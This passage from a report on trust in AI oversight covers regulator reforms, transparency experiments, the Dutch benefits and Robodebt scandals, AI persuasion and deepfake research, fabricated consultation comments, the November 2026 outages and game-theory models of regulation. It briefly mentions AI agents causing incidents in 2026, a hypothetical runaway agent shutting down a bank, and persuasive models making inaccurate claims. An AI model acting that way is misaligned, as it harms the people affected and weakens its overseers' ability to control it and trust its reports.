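Both measured recoveries in public trust came after regulation was separated from promotion of the industry, but the FAA's history shows that this separation isn't enough. Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the agency's main mission in 1996, after an earlier crash. More than 20 years later, Boeing's employees were still doing much of the agency's work. A government could likewise create an AI regulator with no duty to promote the industry, but give it so few engineers that it has to rely on the developers' own tests.

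Published evidence also preceded both recoveries. It probably helps most when someone can explain it briefly. The British agency's advice on whether a food is safe to eat is easy to report, while a decision on a reactor's resistance to earthquakes may fill thousands of pages. AI evaluations are more like the reactor decision because they are hard to summarize.

Slovic's study offers evidence that the power to say no builds trust. Of all the good news the students read about, the only item that raised trust substantially was a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down. But Japan's regulator has used a similar power more strictly than the British agency and is apparently less trusted. People can also resent a refusal, particularly if it raises their electricity bills or removes a product they like.

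Three cases are too few to separate the effects of the reforms from everything else that happened. The British agency began its work when the danger was already fading, while Fukushima's cleanup will take decades. It is reasonable to conclude that these reforms make recovery possible, and that recovery then takes at least several years without another serious failure.

### What experiments on openness found

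The BSE inquiry suggests that officials should have admitted their uncertainty about the safety of beef, but it can't show how the public would have responded. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested a similar choice in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, which reports experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. They randomly gave people different descriptions of a vaccine. Some were vague and reassuring, while others were open about either its strengths or its drawbacks.

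People who learned about the vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and made them more likely to believe conspiracy theories.

*The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports similar experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea, in which transparency had weak and sometimes negative effects on trust. This is understandable, because openness about a poor decision lets people see that it was poor, and their trust should then fall if it is to be warranted.

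The way officials express uncertainty also affects trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust in it only slightly, if at all. Saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more, perhaps because readers could not tell how uncertain it was.

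Suppose an AI regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a popular model can be made to steal its users' passwords. The experiments support giving the public that estimate, explaining what it is based on and saying when a better one will be ready. If the regulator instead announces that the model is dangerous, it will probably be wrong, and if it says nothing, it will repeat the beef ministers' mistake.

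This would probably persuade fewer people to stop using the model than a blunt warning would, at least the first time. Over several warnings, the advantage could reverse. If the regulator issues ten warnings about separate risks of 20% each, the harm will not occur in about eight cases. People who were told "dangerous" each time would count eight false alarms, while people who were told "20%" would have less reason to complain. This is an inference, since each of these experiments measured reactions to a message soon after people read it. In an emergency where nearly everyone must act within hours, a regulator might reasonably give the instruction before the uncertainty, provided it includes both.

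### When the government's own automation fails

Governments use AI as well as regulate it, and how they use it may affect whether people trust them to regulate it. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that the algorithm led to false accusations against 26,000 families and disproportionately targeted those with dual nationality or migrant backgrounds. Many of the accused families had to repay sums that ruined them. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

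Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, was much simpler and involved no AI. From 2015 to 2019, it took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights to find those who had been overpaid benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other half. The annual total is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The person would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight without work, and the government would demand money back.

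The government raised about 470,000 debts in this way before admitting the method was unlawful. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The department that ran it, now called Services Australia, was also slow to notice OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach.

Both scandals reversed the burden of proof, so that people with little money had to show that a computer was wrong. An AI regulator asks companies to test their systems, keep people in charge of important decisions and let those affected appeal. If a government has ignored these rules itself, companies can easily respond by pointing that out, and the public has reason to doubt that officials would recognise a faulty system.

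General trust figures don't show a consistent effect. Trust in the Dutch national government fell from 44% in 2023 to 39% in 2025, after a similar fall in the previous two years. In Australia it rose from 46% to 51%, and trust in the civil service rose from 50% to 60%, even though the royal commission reported in 2023. Other events may explain both trends. For example, the Dutch government collapsed again in 2025. Australia elected a new government in 2022, which set up the royal commission and could blame its predecessors.

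The OECD asked directly about governments' future use of AI, offering six hopeful expectations:

| Expectation of government agencies using AI | Share who are confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final decisions in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where they use AI | 34% |
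| Protection of personal information | 32% |

About 35% of people were not confident in any of the six, while 22% were confident in five or six. People expect efficiency more than fairness. This is roughly what they would expect after the Dutch and Australian scandals, but the pattern is similar in countries that had no such scandal. Many may have known too little to judge, since up to a quarter gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know.

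Individuals who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust are not always more optimistic. More than 40% of people in Norway and Iceland were sceptical, even though most people in both countries trust the national government. Switzerland also has high trust but was relatively optimistic. Norwegians who trust their government can be more optimistic than those who don't, while Norwegians as a whole are less optimistic than the Swiss. A trusted government therefore can't assume that people will trust its use of AI.

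Optimism was most strongly linked to confidence that the government will regulate new technologies appropriately. The OECD sees a potential cycle in which good regulation makes people more comfortable with government AI, and good government AI improves trust. The cycle could also run in reverse after a scandal. The survey can't show whether confidence in regulation leads to optimism or the other way around, and it had no question about whether past failures had changed people's opinions of AI regulators.

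An independent body can limit the damage if it oversees the government's systems as well. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of data on applicants' nationality. Australia's ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017 but did not settle whether the scheme was legal, and it continued for more than two years afterward.

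## How AI-generated falsehoods could weaken trust and oversight

Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal were real, so people who lost trust because of them had good reason to. AI also lets anyone invent a scandal and, within minutes, make a convincing recording of a regulator accepting a bribe. Many people fear that such fakes will destroy the remaining trust.

A fake can weaken oversight only if several things happen in turn. Someone has to make it, and enough people have to see it. Those people must then either believe it or become so unsure of what is true that they doubt real information too. That belief or doubt has to lower their trust in an institution, and the lost trust has to make some oversight task harder. The process can stop at any of these steps, so the fact that AI makes fakes easy to produce is weak evidence of harm to oversight.

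False belief and general doubt are different problems. If a fake recording convinces people that a regulator took a bribe, proof that it is fake may change their minds, but people who doubt everything they see will doubt the proof as well.

### Production and exposure

AI has made falsehoods easier to produce. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, and that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use it to hold text conversations with voters. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in January 2026 of AI "swarms", in which many AI agents run fake accounts that coordinate and adapt to the people they talk to. Older networks of fake accounts were often detectable because they repeated the same text, but a swarm can word every post differently.

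It is much less clear that people see more falsehoods as a result. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They noted that the internet already contained far more false material than anyone could read, and that most people paid it little attention. Those who sought it out tended to distrust mainstream institutions already, and they had plenty of it before AI. Better fakes would also add little, because a real photograph with a false caption often misleads people just as well.

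*Echoes of Doubt*, a Dutch paper on teaching people about generative AI, notes that internet users encounter misinformation less often than most people assume, although public concern about it is relatively high. Exposure is also very uneven. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of the American Twitter users they studied accounted for 80% of exposure to fake-news sites during the 2016 election.

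Altay and Mercier made a related argument with Alberto Acerbi in 2022, that people's failure to believe reliable information may do more damage than their belief in false information. Suppose 5% of what people read is false and they believe 30% of it. Accepted falsehoods then make up 1.5% of everything they read (0.05 × 0.30). The other 95% is reliable, so a fall of only 1.6 percentage points in the share of it that people believe would do equal damage (0.95 × 1.6 ≈ 1.5).

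If AI doubled the share of information that is false from 5% to 10%, the falsehoods people accept would rise from 1.5% to 3% of what they read. If fear of fakes instead reduced belief in reliable information from 60% to 55%, people would wrongly reject another 4.8% of what they read, which is about three times as much damage.

The illustration's main weakness is that it treats every item as equally important. One false report that an AI security update contains spyware could matter more than a thousand false stories about celebrities, if it appeared on the day everyone needed to install the update. Averages also hide effects on small groups, and someone who wanted to stop an AI law would need to mislead only a few legislators.

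### Persuading people

The sceptics wrote before AI models were good at political conversation, and conversation is more persuasive than a post or a leaflet. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement twice on a 100-point scale, and between the two ratings most of them talked with one of 19 AI models instructed to change their mind. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

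People who talked with the AI moved an average of 9.4 points further towards its position than a control group who didn't. Those who had disagreed with it at the start moved 15.2 points. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

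Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people have feared most, added only about 0.4 points. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, and the ones that made the most claims tended to be less accurate:

| | Factual claims per conversation | Share inaccurate | Inaccurate claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average conversation | 5.6 | 16.0% | 0.9 |
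| Most persuasive combination of model and methods | 22.1 | 29.7% | 6.6 |

The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product, though, rather than what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no sign that false claims made the models more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims. Someone who wants to mislead the public therefore gains no obvious advantage over an honest opponent using the same technology.

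Honest uses of AI can reduce false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported experiments in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with an AI model. The model responded to the specific evidence each person gave, and their belief fell by about 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. An AI regulator could offer a similar chatbot after a disputed decision, although people who distrust the regulator may not agree to use it.

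AI has become more persuasive since these experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion contest, and elite debaters, including four world champions. Safeguards in the leading companies' products would not keep this ability from everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues took an open model small enough to run on a laptop and trained a second model to choose its most persuasive replies. This raised the open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o.

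Low exposure would again limit the effect. Participants were paid, and few voters would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot. If a campaign got 1% of voters to do so and moved them by 9.4 points, average opinion would shift by about 0.09 points, of which perhaps 0.04 would remain after a month. That could still matter in a close election, such as some of those in the American midterms of November 2026, but it would hardly register in most polls. The effect would be larger if people had these conversations with a chatbot they already used every day and its developer had quietly instructed it to argue for one side.

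These experiments measured opinions on policies, not trust in institutions, so they are most directly relevant to an AI overseer's mandate. An AI company that opposed a licensing law could use chatbots to argue, with mostly accurate claims, that the law would raise prices or help China. The regulator might then never get its powers, even though the public would be no worse informed about its honesty.

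### Making people doubt what is true

Doubt can spread even when nobody has faked anything. At the end of 2018, the government of Gabon released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had been ill and out of sight for months. Bongo looked odd, and critics suggested the video was a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup, citing the video as part of their reason. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* reports that forensic analysis never found any manipulation. Gabonese people already had reasons to distrust their government, which had said little about the president's health, so the suspicion of a deepfake probably added to an existing crisis.

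An early British experiment, published in 2020, tried to measure this kind of doubt. Researchers used a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. They randomly assigned 2,005 people to watch one of three versions, then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump the name in question:

| Version | Believed it | Did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip of the insult | 14.9% | 35.1% |
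| 26-second clip ending with the insult | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video, which reveals the trick | 16.9% | 27.5% |

People who saw the deceptive clips were no more likely to say that Obama had made the insult than people who saw the trick explained, but more of them were left unsure. Those who were unsure reported less trust in political news on social media, even after the researchers accounted for how much they had trusted it before.

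This effect on trust was tiny. The deceptive clips made people about 8.5 percentage points more likely to be unsure, and being unsure was associated with trust 0.175 points lower on a four-point scale. Multiplying the two gives a fall of about 0.015 points. The researchers did not randomly assign people to be unsure, so something else about those people may explain even this small difference. Some may also have answered "don't know" because nobody can be certain what Obama says in private.

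Warnings about fakes may cause more doubt than the fakes themselves. In a 2024 study, Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures reduced belief in false statements but also made people more sceptical of true ones. Such a measure can do net harm if most of what people read is true, because it then casts doubt on more true statements than false ones. A regulator that repeatedly warns people about AI fakes might therefore reduce trust in its own announcements.

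More doubt can also make people value a source they consider reliable. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which showed a random group of its readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* reports these effects:

| Outcome | Effect of the demonstration |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | Up 0.3 standard deviations |
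| Trust in news, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | Down 0.1 standard deviations |
| Daily visits to the newspaper's digital content, soon afterwards | Up 2.5% |
| Subscribers kept after five months | Up 1.1% |

If answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average reader from the 50th to the 46th percentile of readers' original trust levels. The last figure in the table corresponds to a drop of about a third in cancellations, which implies that the demonstration reduced the number of subscribers leaving over the five months from roughly 3 in 100 to about 2 in 100.

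Readers therefore trusted the newspaper slightly less but used it more. Campante and colleagues measured real behaviour over months, so this is better evidence than a survey taken minutes after people watch a video. It also shows why people may keep relying on an institution even when they say they trust it less. If fakes are widespread, even a source that people only half trust becomes more valuable, provided the alternatives look worse.

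A new AI regulator could not count on the same benefit, because these readers had already chosen *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and many were paying for it. People who have never heard of a regulator, or who see it as an arm of the party they oppose, have no similar habit of relying on it and might turn to a politician or an influencer instead.

Even if fakes reduced trust in a regulator as much as the demonstration reduced trust in news, the effect on compliance would probably be small. Trust and compliance have a correlation of about 0.1 in most research. If this correlation were entirely causal, a fall of 0.1 standard deviations in trust would reduce compliance by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 standard deviations. For a rule that half the population follows, compliance would fall by about half a percentage point. Years of exposure to fakes could have a larger effect than one demonstration, but nobody has measured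 this, and people might also get used to fakes.

### The liar's dividend

Because people know that convincing fakes exist, a person can benefit from dismissing true evidence as fabricated. This benefit is called the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians, and some then saw an invented response in which the politician claimed the story was false.

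The researchers proposed two ways a politician could gain support by falsely claiming that a real scandal is fake. The claim might make people unsure whether the scandal happened, or it might rally supporters by accusing political opponents or the media of an attack. Both kinds of claim raised support for the politician, including among voters from the other party. *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, Williamson's summary of the research, adds that a false denial worked better than an apology or silence.

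The false denials did not reduce general trust in the media, so this evidence does not support the fear that each one makes people doubt everything. They were also largely ineffective when people could watch a video of the scandal. But Schiff and colleagues ran these experiments before convincing AI video became widely available, so video may no longer give the same protection.

Evidence about AI incidents would be especially easy to dismiss, because most of it is text. An inspector or whistleblower would usually have agent logs, test reports or emails, which anyone could fake long before AI. A developer could deny an incident by saying that a rival or a disgruntled employee had made up the evidence. In the known incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic generally admitted what their agents had done, although OpenAI said it could not confirm the researchers' allegation about RubyGems.

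A denial helps a guilty company more when people think fake evidence is common. Suppose that every company accused of hiding an incident denies it, whether or not it is guilty. The denial is then not evidence either way, and a sensible person would judge a leaked log by how often such logs are genuine. If 1 in 100 is fake, there is a 99% chance that the log is real, so the company is probably guilty. If other people's forgeries raise that share to 30 in 100, the chance falls to 70%, which may be too low to justify a large fine even though the company is guilty.

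Independent evidence restores much of the certainty. If the victim of a hack also has a matching log, each log has a 30% chance of being fake, and one forger could not have made both, then the chance that both are fake is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. In the Medicare breach, for example, OpenAI's records and the Australian agency's own systems could be checked against each other.

A regulator can also settle the question in advance by requiring developers to send it a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code calculated from the file. Changing one character of the log would produce a different code, so a later copy that matches the fingerprint must be the file the company had on that day. The regulator would not have to see the contents, so the company could keep its trade secrets. The fingerprint would stop a company from disowning its own records afterwards, but it would not show whether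 the log was complete when the company made it.

A prompt fact-check from a source they trust may be enough to persuade the public. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate the benefit of a false denial. The fact-checker needs a reputation of its own, which is another reason for an AI regulator to build one before the first disputed incident.

### Fabricated comments in public consultations

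Many regulators invite comments from the public before they make rules. This gives them information they lack and helps make the rules legitimate. Fabricated comments can undermine both benefits, even if they don't persuade any voters.

The best-known case dates from 2017 and did not require advanced AI. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, asked for comments on its plan to repeal "net neutrality", the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student had used software to submit about 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented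 names.

Most of the FCC's commissioners already supported repeal, so the fake comments probably did not decide the result. But they made it almost impossible to learn from the docket what the public thought. If the attorney general was right, about 4 million comments were genuine, yet anyone who disliked them could dismiss them as fake.

Much of the 2017 fraud was easy to spot because the comments used a small number of templates, a clue that AI removes. Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, showed this in 2019 by using an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a health-care proposal in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments the government received. Weiss asked people to tell the AI comments from human ones, and they did no better than guessing. He told the officials, who removed the AI comments.

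A more recent case shows how hard it can be to know what happened. In June 2025, the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area rejected rules that would have reduced sales of gas water heaters and furnaces. It had received more than 20,000 objections, far more than usual. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that a consultant had organised the campaign through CiviClick, a company that offers AI tools for sending messages to officials. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the named senders, some replied that they had not written.

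A comment to a regulator is fraudulent if it uses someone's name without permission or invents a person, whether or not AI wrote it. A nurse who asks a chatbot to turn rough notes on a medical AI system into a clear letter is giving the regulator useful information. Even software that detected AI-written text perfectly would therefore flag honest people like this nurse.

Regulators could detect fake comments by asking commenters to prove their identity, but this would discourage AI company employees who want to criticise their employer. Contacting a random sample of commenters would discourage fewer of them. If a regulator received 20,000 comments and successfully contacted 400 randomly chosen senders, it could estimate the share of fakes to within about 5 percentage points. However, real people often don't reply, so a missing reply is only weak evidence that a comment is fake.

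Regulators should rely mainly on the arguments in comments, as American law already expects, because repeating a bad argument 10,000 times doesn't make it better. To learn how many people support a rule, a random-sample survey is far more reliable than counting messages that anyone can send. For AI rules, the danger may be greatest where officials have little other evidence of public opinion and the companies affected have both the best writing tools and the most to lose.

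### The November 2026 technology outages

In November 2026, a series of technical failures drew widespread suspicion to AI. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, and Matthews (2026), in *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages*, describe the main ones and the explanations that officials and companies gave:

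| Date | What failed | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and workplace services | A hidden defect in a network fix that had begun in the summer |
| 13 November | The FAA's network, which stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours | A data overload involving a newly installed router |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's banking services | A software bug |
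| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, including security patches |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft also said that AI had not caused its outage. These statements were plausible. Whittaker, who has reported on computer security for more than a decade, writes in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* (2026) that large outages almost never turn out to be cyberattacks.

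Many Americans did not believe them. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, a poll of 1,050 likely voters that began the day after the NSA outage, found that 46% thought the problems were part of a coordinated cyberattack on American infrastructure, 28% thought they were a coincidence, and 26% were not sure. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) found that 65% were worried about major cyberattacks. The two-thirds who thought outages had become more frequent had reason to think so, because outage reports were at their highest weekly level in a year.

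Rasmussen's result leaves out the possibility that some outages had a common cause but no attacker. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the NSA's network had failed to restart properly after staff patched a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped to find the flaw, and organisations were hurrying to fix it before hackers could use it. AI therefore contributed indirectly to at least one outage, and people who suspected a connection were not entirely wrong.

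*Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports an estimate by PeakMetrics, a company that monitors social media, that bots wrote about 30% of the posts promoting conspiracy theories about several tech outages. One fabricated statement attributed to JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, encouraged speculation about North Korean and Russian hackers.

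But bots were also common in ordinary discussion. During an outage at Workday, a business software company, bots wrote 34% of conspiracy posts and 27% of other posts, so their posts were only somewhat more likely than other people's to be conspiratorial. Removing the bots' posts would have left about 70% of the conspiracy posts, although some of the people who wrote them may have been responding to bots. It is also unclear who ran the bot accounts and how many of them used AI to write.

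Prominent people with millions of followers spread suspicion under their own names, without needing deepfakes. Matthews reports that Laura Loomer, a well-known supporter of President Trump, accused the country's leaders of lying about a coordinated attack. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, suggested that it would be the greatest coincidence in history. The commentator Meghan McCain said that nobody who had lived through COVID believed it was a coincidence, which suggests that distrust from one crisis can carry over to the next.

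The government made matters worse by contradicting itself. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed a contractor for the FAA's failure and said AI was not responsible. *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, then went on television and repeated a theory from an unnamed person in the technology industry that AI had caused the outages. Mullin said AI could rewrite software so quickly that each change would disrupt something else, but he offered no evidence that this had happened (Edwards, *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*). A citizen who heard both secretaries could reasonably conclude that the government did not know the cause.

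Slow explanations also left room for speculation. Sabin reports that on the second day of Microsoft's outage, speculative posts nearly tripled, and almost one in five posts offered an alternative explanation. Officials therefore have to say something quickly, even if only that they don't know yet.

None of this shows that the outages reduced trust in the people who oversee AI, because the polls did not measure trust in those people and no comparable poll was taken just before the outages. The more immediate problem is that nobody was clearly responsible for finding out whether AI was involved. Each company investigated itself, and several cabinet members spoke for the government.

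An AI overseer could fill that gap if it had engineers who could tell a faulty router from a runaway agent and the power to inspect a company's logs within hours. It would also need to establish when AI was not at fault, since lawmakers who blame AI for a router failure may pass rules that leave the real weakness in place. Without such an overseer, a developer whose agent really did shut down a bank could deny it by pointing out that a cabinet secretary blamed AI without evidence in November 2026, and many people would find the denial believable.

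## Whether low-trust societies can sustain credible AI oversight

Many governments will have to oversee AI without the trust of most of their citizens. Their oversight is credible if companies expect the overseer to act on what it finds, and if outsiders can check whether it did. Pessimists think such oversight cannot last without public trust. Others reply that people have long designed constitutions on the assumption that officials might abuse their power, and that courts, auditors and rival agencies can do much of what trust does in other societies.

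### How distrust could undo oversight

The pessimistic argument is that distrust weakens oversight, which in turn deepens distrust. Voters who distrust the agency that oversees AI elect politicians who reverse its mandate, and the public stops believing its warnings. Its best staff leave, since few engineers want to work for a weak agency with a bad reputation. Companies and users then realise that the agency can no longer catch them, more of them evade its rules, and voters conclude that they were right to distrust it.

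Governments do reverse AI mandates. In January 2025, on the first day of his new term, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. But there is little sign that distrust of AI oversight caused this. In the seven-country survey, people who distrusted their government were about as likely as others to say that AI needs regulation. Executive orders are also unusually easy to reverse, because the next president can revoke them by signing a new one.

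There is better evidence that people disbelieve warnings from authorities they distrust. During the pandemic, compliance was about 11 percentage points lower among people with low trust than among people with high trust. A distrusted agency would therefore lose part of its audience, but far from all of it.

The claim about staff is the least certain. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president, and later joined Anthropic. One departure is weak evidence of the effects of public distrust, and AI companies pay so much more than governments that even an admired agency would lose engineers to them.

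Tax research supports the claim about evasion, although the effects are modest and most of the evidence concerns individuals rather than large companies.

Nobody has observed the whole four-step circle in AI oversight. Even if each step had a 60% chance of happening once the previous one had, all four would happen only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Any one step could still do damage on its own.

### When distrust is justified

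Low trust may also be an accurate judgement. *Trust in Government Redux* (Norris, 2022) compared public trust in political institutions in about 80 societies with experts' ratings of how well those institutions worked. Norris classed each society as open or closed according to how freely people could speak and get information from independent sources.

In the 43 open societies, people trusted their institutions more where experts rated them as more effective, less corrupt and more democratic. Italy and Spain, for example, scored far lower than Norway, Sweden and Denmark on both trust and quality of government. In the 35 closed societies, trust had no significant link to control of corruption or government effectiveness, and people expressed more trust the more autocratic their country was. Some respondents there may have been afraid to answer honestly.

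Norris calls people cynical if they distrust institutions that work well, and credulous if they trust institutions that work badly. Sceptics base their opinion on the institution's record. *In Praise of Skepticism*, a lecture summary from WAPOR, an association of opinion researchers, reports Norris's conclusion that people commonly underestimate the risks of credulous trust.

Citizens of a low-trust democracy may come to trust a good AI regulator, because they judge institutions partly on their records. But their distrust is also a sign that the country's institutions work less well, so any substitute for trust has to work even when the regulator is bad as well as unpopular.

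The public may also judge AI less accurately than it judges government in general. Among open societies, the link between trust and performance was consistent only where people were more educated. In less educated societies it mostly disappeared, and for government effectiveness it was reversed. Norris attributes this to the knowledge and skills needed to judge a government. Few people anywhere have the skills to judge tests of an AI model.

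### Building distrust into institutions

John Braithwaite, who helped develop responsive regulation, argued in a 1998 essay that a society can combine trust between people with distrust built into its institutions. Because more trust creates more chances for betrayal, he wanted institutions to assume betrayal would happen and include checks against it, so that people could more safely trust each other in everyday dealings. For instance, an AI inspector and a company's engineer can talk more frankly if both know that someone else will review the inspector's conclusions.

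One objection is that someone must then watch the reviewer, and someone else must watch that person. Braithwaite proposed arranging the guardians in a circle, each watching the others, so that nobody's judgment is final.

Suppose an auditor, an agency and a court each have a 20% chance of being under a company's influence. If the auditor reports only to the agency, and only the agency can go to court, a dangerous finding leads to action only when all three are free of the company's influence, which happens 51% of the time (0.8³). If each of them can get the evidence and raise the alarm without the others, the company escapes only when it influences all three, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

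The second figure holds only if the three bodies are independent. If one president appoints all their leaders, or they all rely on tests that the company ran, a single failure could disable all three.

### When sceptical users keep a regulator honest

Several research teams have used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to study when this kind of scepticism works. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users deciding whether to use an AI product, developers deciding whether to make it safe, and regulators deciding whether to enforce the rules strictly. People in each group tend to copy whoever in their group is doing best, so successful choices spread.

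In the main example, a user gains 4 from a safe product, and a developer gains 4 when someone uses its product. The developer gives up 0.5 to make the product safe, and loses 1.5 if a strict regulator penalizes it for an unsafe one. The regulator gains 4 when people use AI, for instance through a sales tax. It gives up 0.5 to enforce the rules strictly and another 0.5 when it punishes a developer. The table adds the assumption that a user loses 0.4 from an unsafe product. Each cell lists the payoffs to the user, the developer and the regulator, in that order.

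| Developer's product | Regulator | Users who always use AI | Users who use AI only if the regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Strict | 4, 3.5, 3.5 | 4, 3.5, 3.5 |
| Safe | Lax | 4, 3.5, 4 | 0, −0.5, 0 |
| Unsafe | Strict | −0.4, 2.5, 3 | −0.4, 2.5, 3 |
| Unsafe | Lax | −0.4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |

If users always use AI, a lax regulator does better than a strict one whatever the developer does, so regulators become lax. Developers then earn 4 from unsafe products and only 3.5 from safe ones, so they choose unsafe ones. Users lose 0.4 each time they use AI, and eventually stop using it. A larger penalty would not help, because no regulator would impose it.

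The result changes if users check the regulator's record before deciding whether to use AI. When everyone behaves well, becoming lax would reduce the regulator's payoff from 3.5 to 0, because users would leave. Cutting corners would reduce a developer's payoff from 3.5 to 2.5, and giving up AI would reduce a user's from 4 to 0. Nobody gains by changing, so good behaviour sustains itself.

Not every user has to check the regulator's record. If a share x of users check it and the rest refuse to use AI at all, strict enforcement of safe products is worthwhile for the regulator when 4x is greater than 0.5, or when x is above 12.5%. Safety is worthwhile for developers when 1.5x is greater than 0.5, or when x is above a third, provided that all regulators are strict. People who always refuse AI or always use it, whatever the regulator does, give the regulator no reason to improve. Only the users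 who check its record, the sceptics in Norris's terms, influence what it does.

The cost of enforcement matters just as much. Alalawi and colleagues also tried a cost of 5 instead of 0.5. A strict regulator then earns 4 − 5 = −1 even when everyone else behaves well, so it does better by not enforcing the rules. Users' scepticism is therefore a poor substitute for funding the regulator. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that regulation could be this expensive for highly sophisticated technology, and recommend that governments pay for the expertise and computing power that testing requires.

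#### How users learn the regulator's record

In the 2024 model, users know whether a regulator is strict. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators, who can either investigate regulators or make an uninformed recommendation. If p is the chance that an uninformed recommendation is wrong, b is the reputation a commentator gains by being right and w is the reputation lost by being wrong, investigating is worthwhile only if it costs less than p(b + w). With p = 0.5 and both b and w equal to 1, the limit is 1, so a commentator would investigate at a cost of 0.5 but not 5. Few news organisations could afford to examine how a regulator tested an advanced model, so public money or published test results might be needed to lower the cost.

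*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models AI development without a regulator, where users rely on the media alone. The model was run from more than a million different starting mixtures of users and developers, and in 38.6% of cases it ended with only unsafe products and nobody willing to use them.

In one pair of simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues with the same costs and benefits, safe products survived when 50% of developers were making them at the start but died out when 45% were. This supports the pessimists, since a low-trust society might start below such a threshold. But the researchers also simulated smaller populations in which people occasionally tried something new, and these recovered even when no developer was safe and no user was willing to use the products at the start.

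Good reporting can also undermine itself by making most products safe. Users then stop paying for it and trust every product, and developers start cutting corners again.

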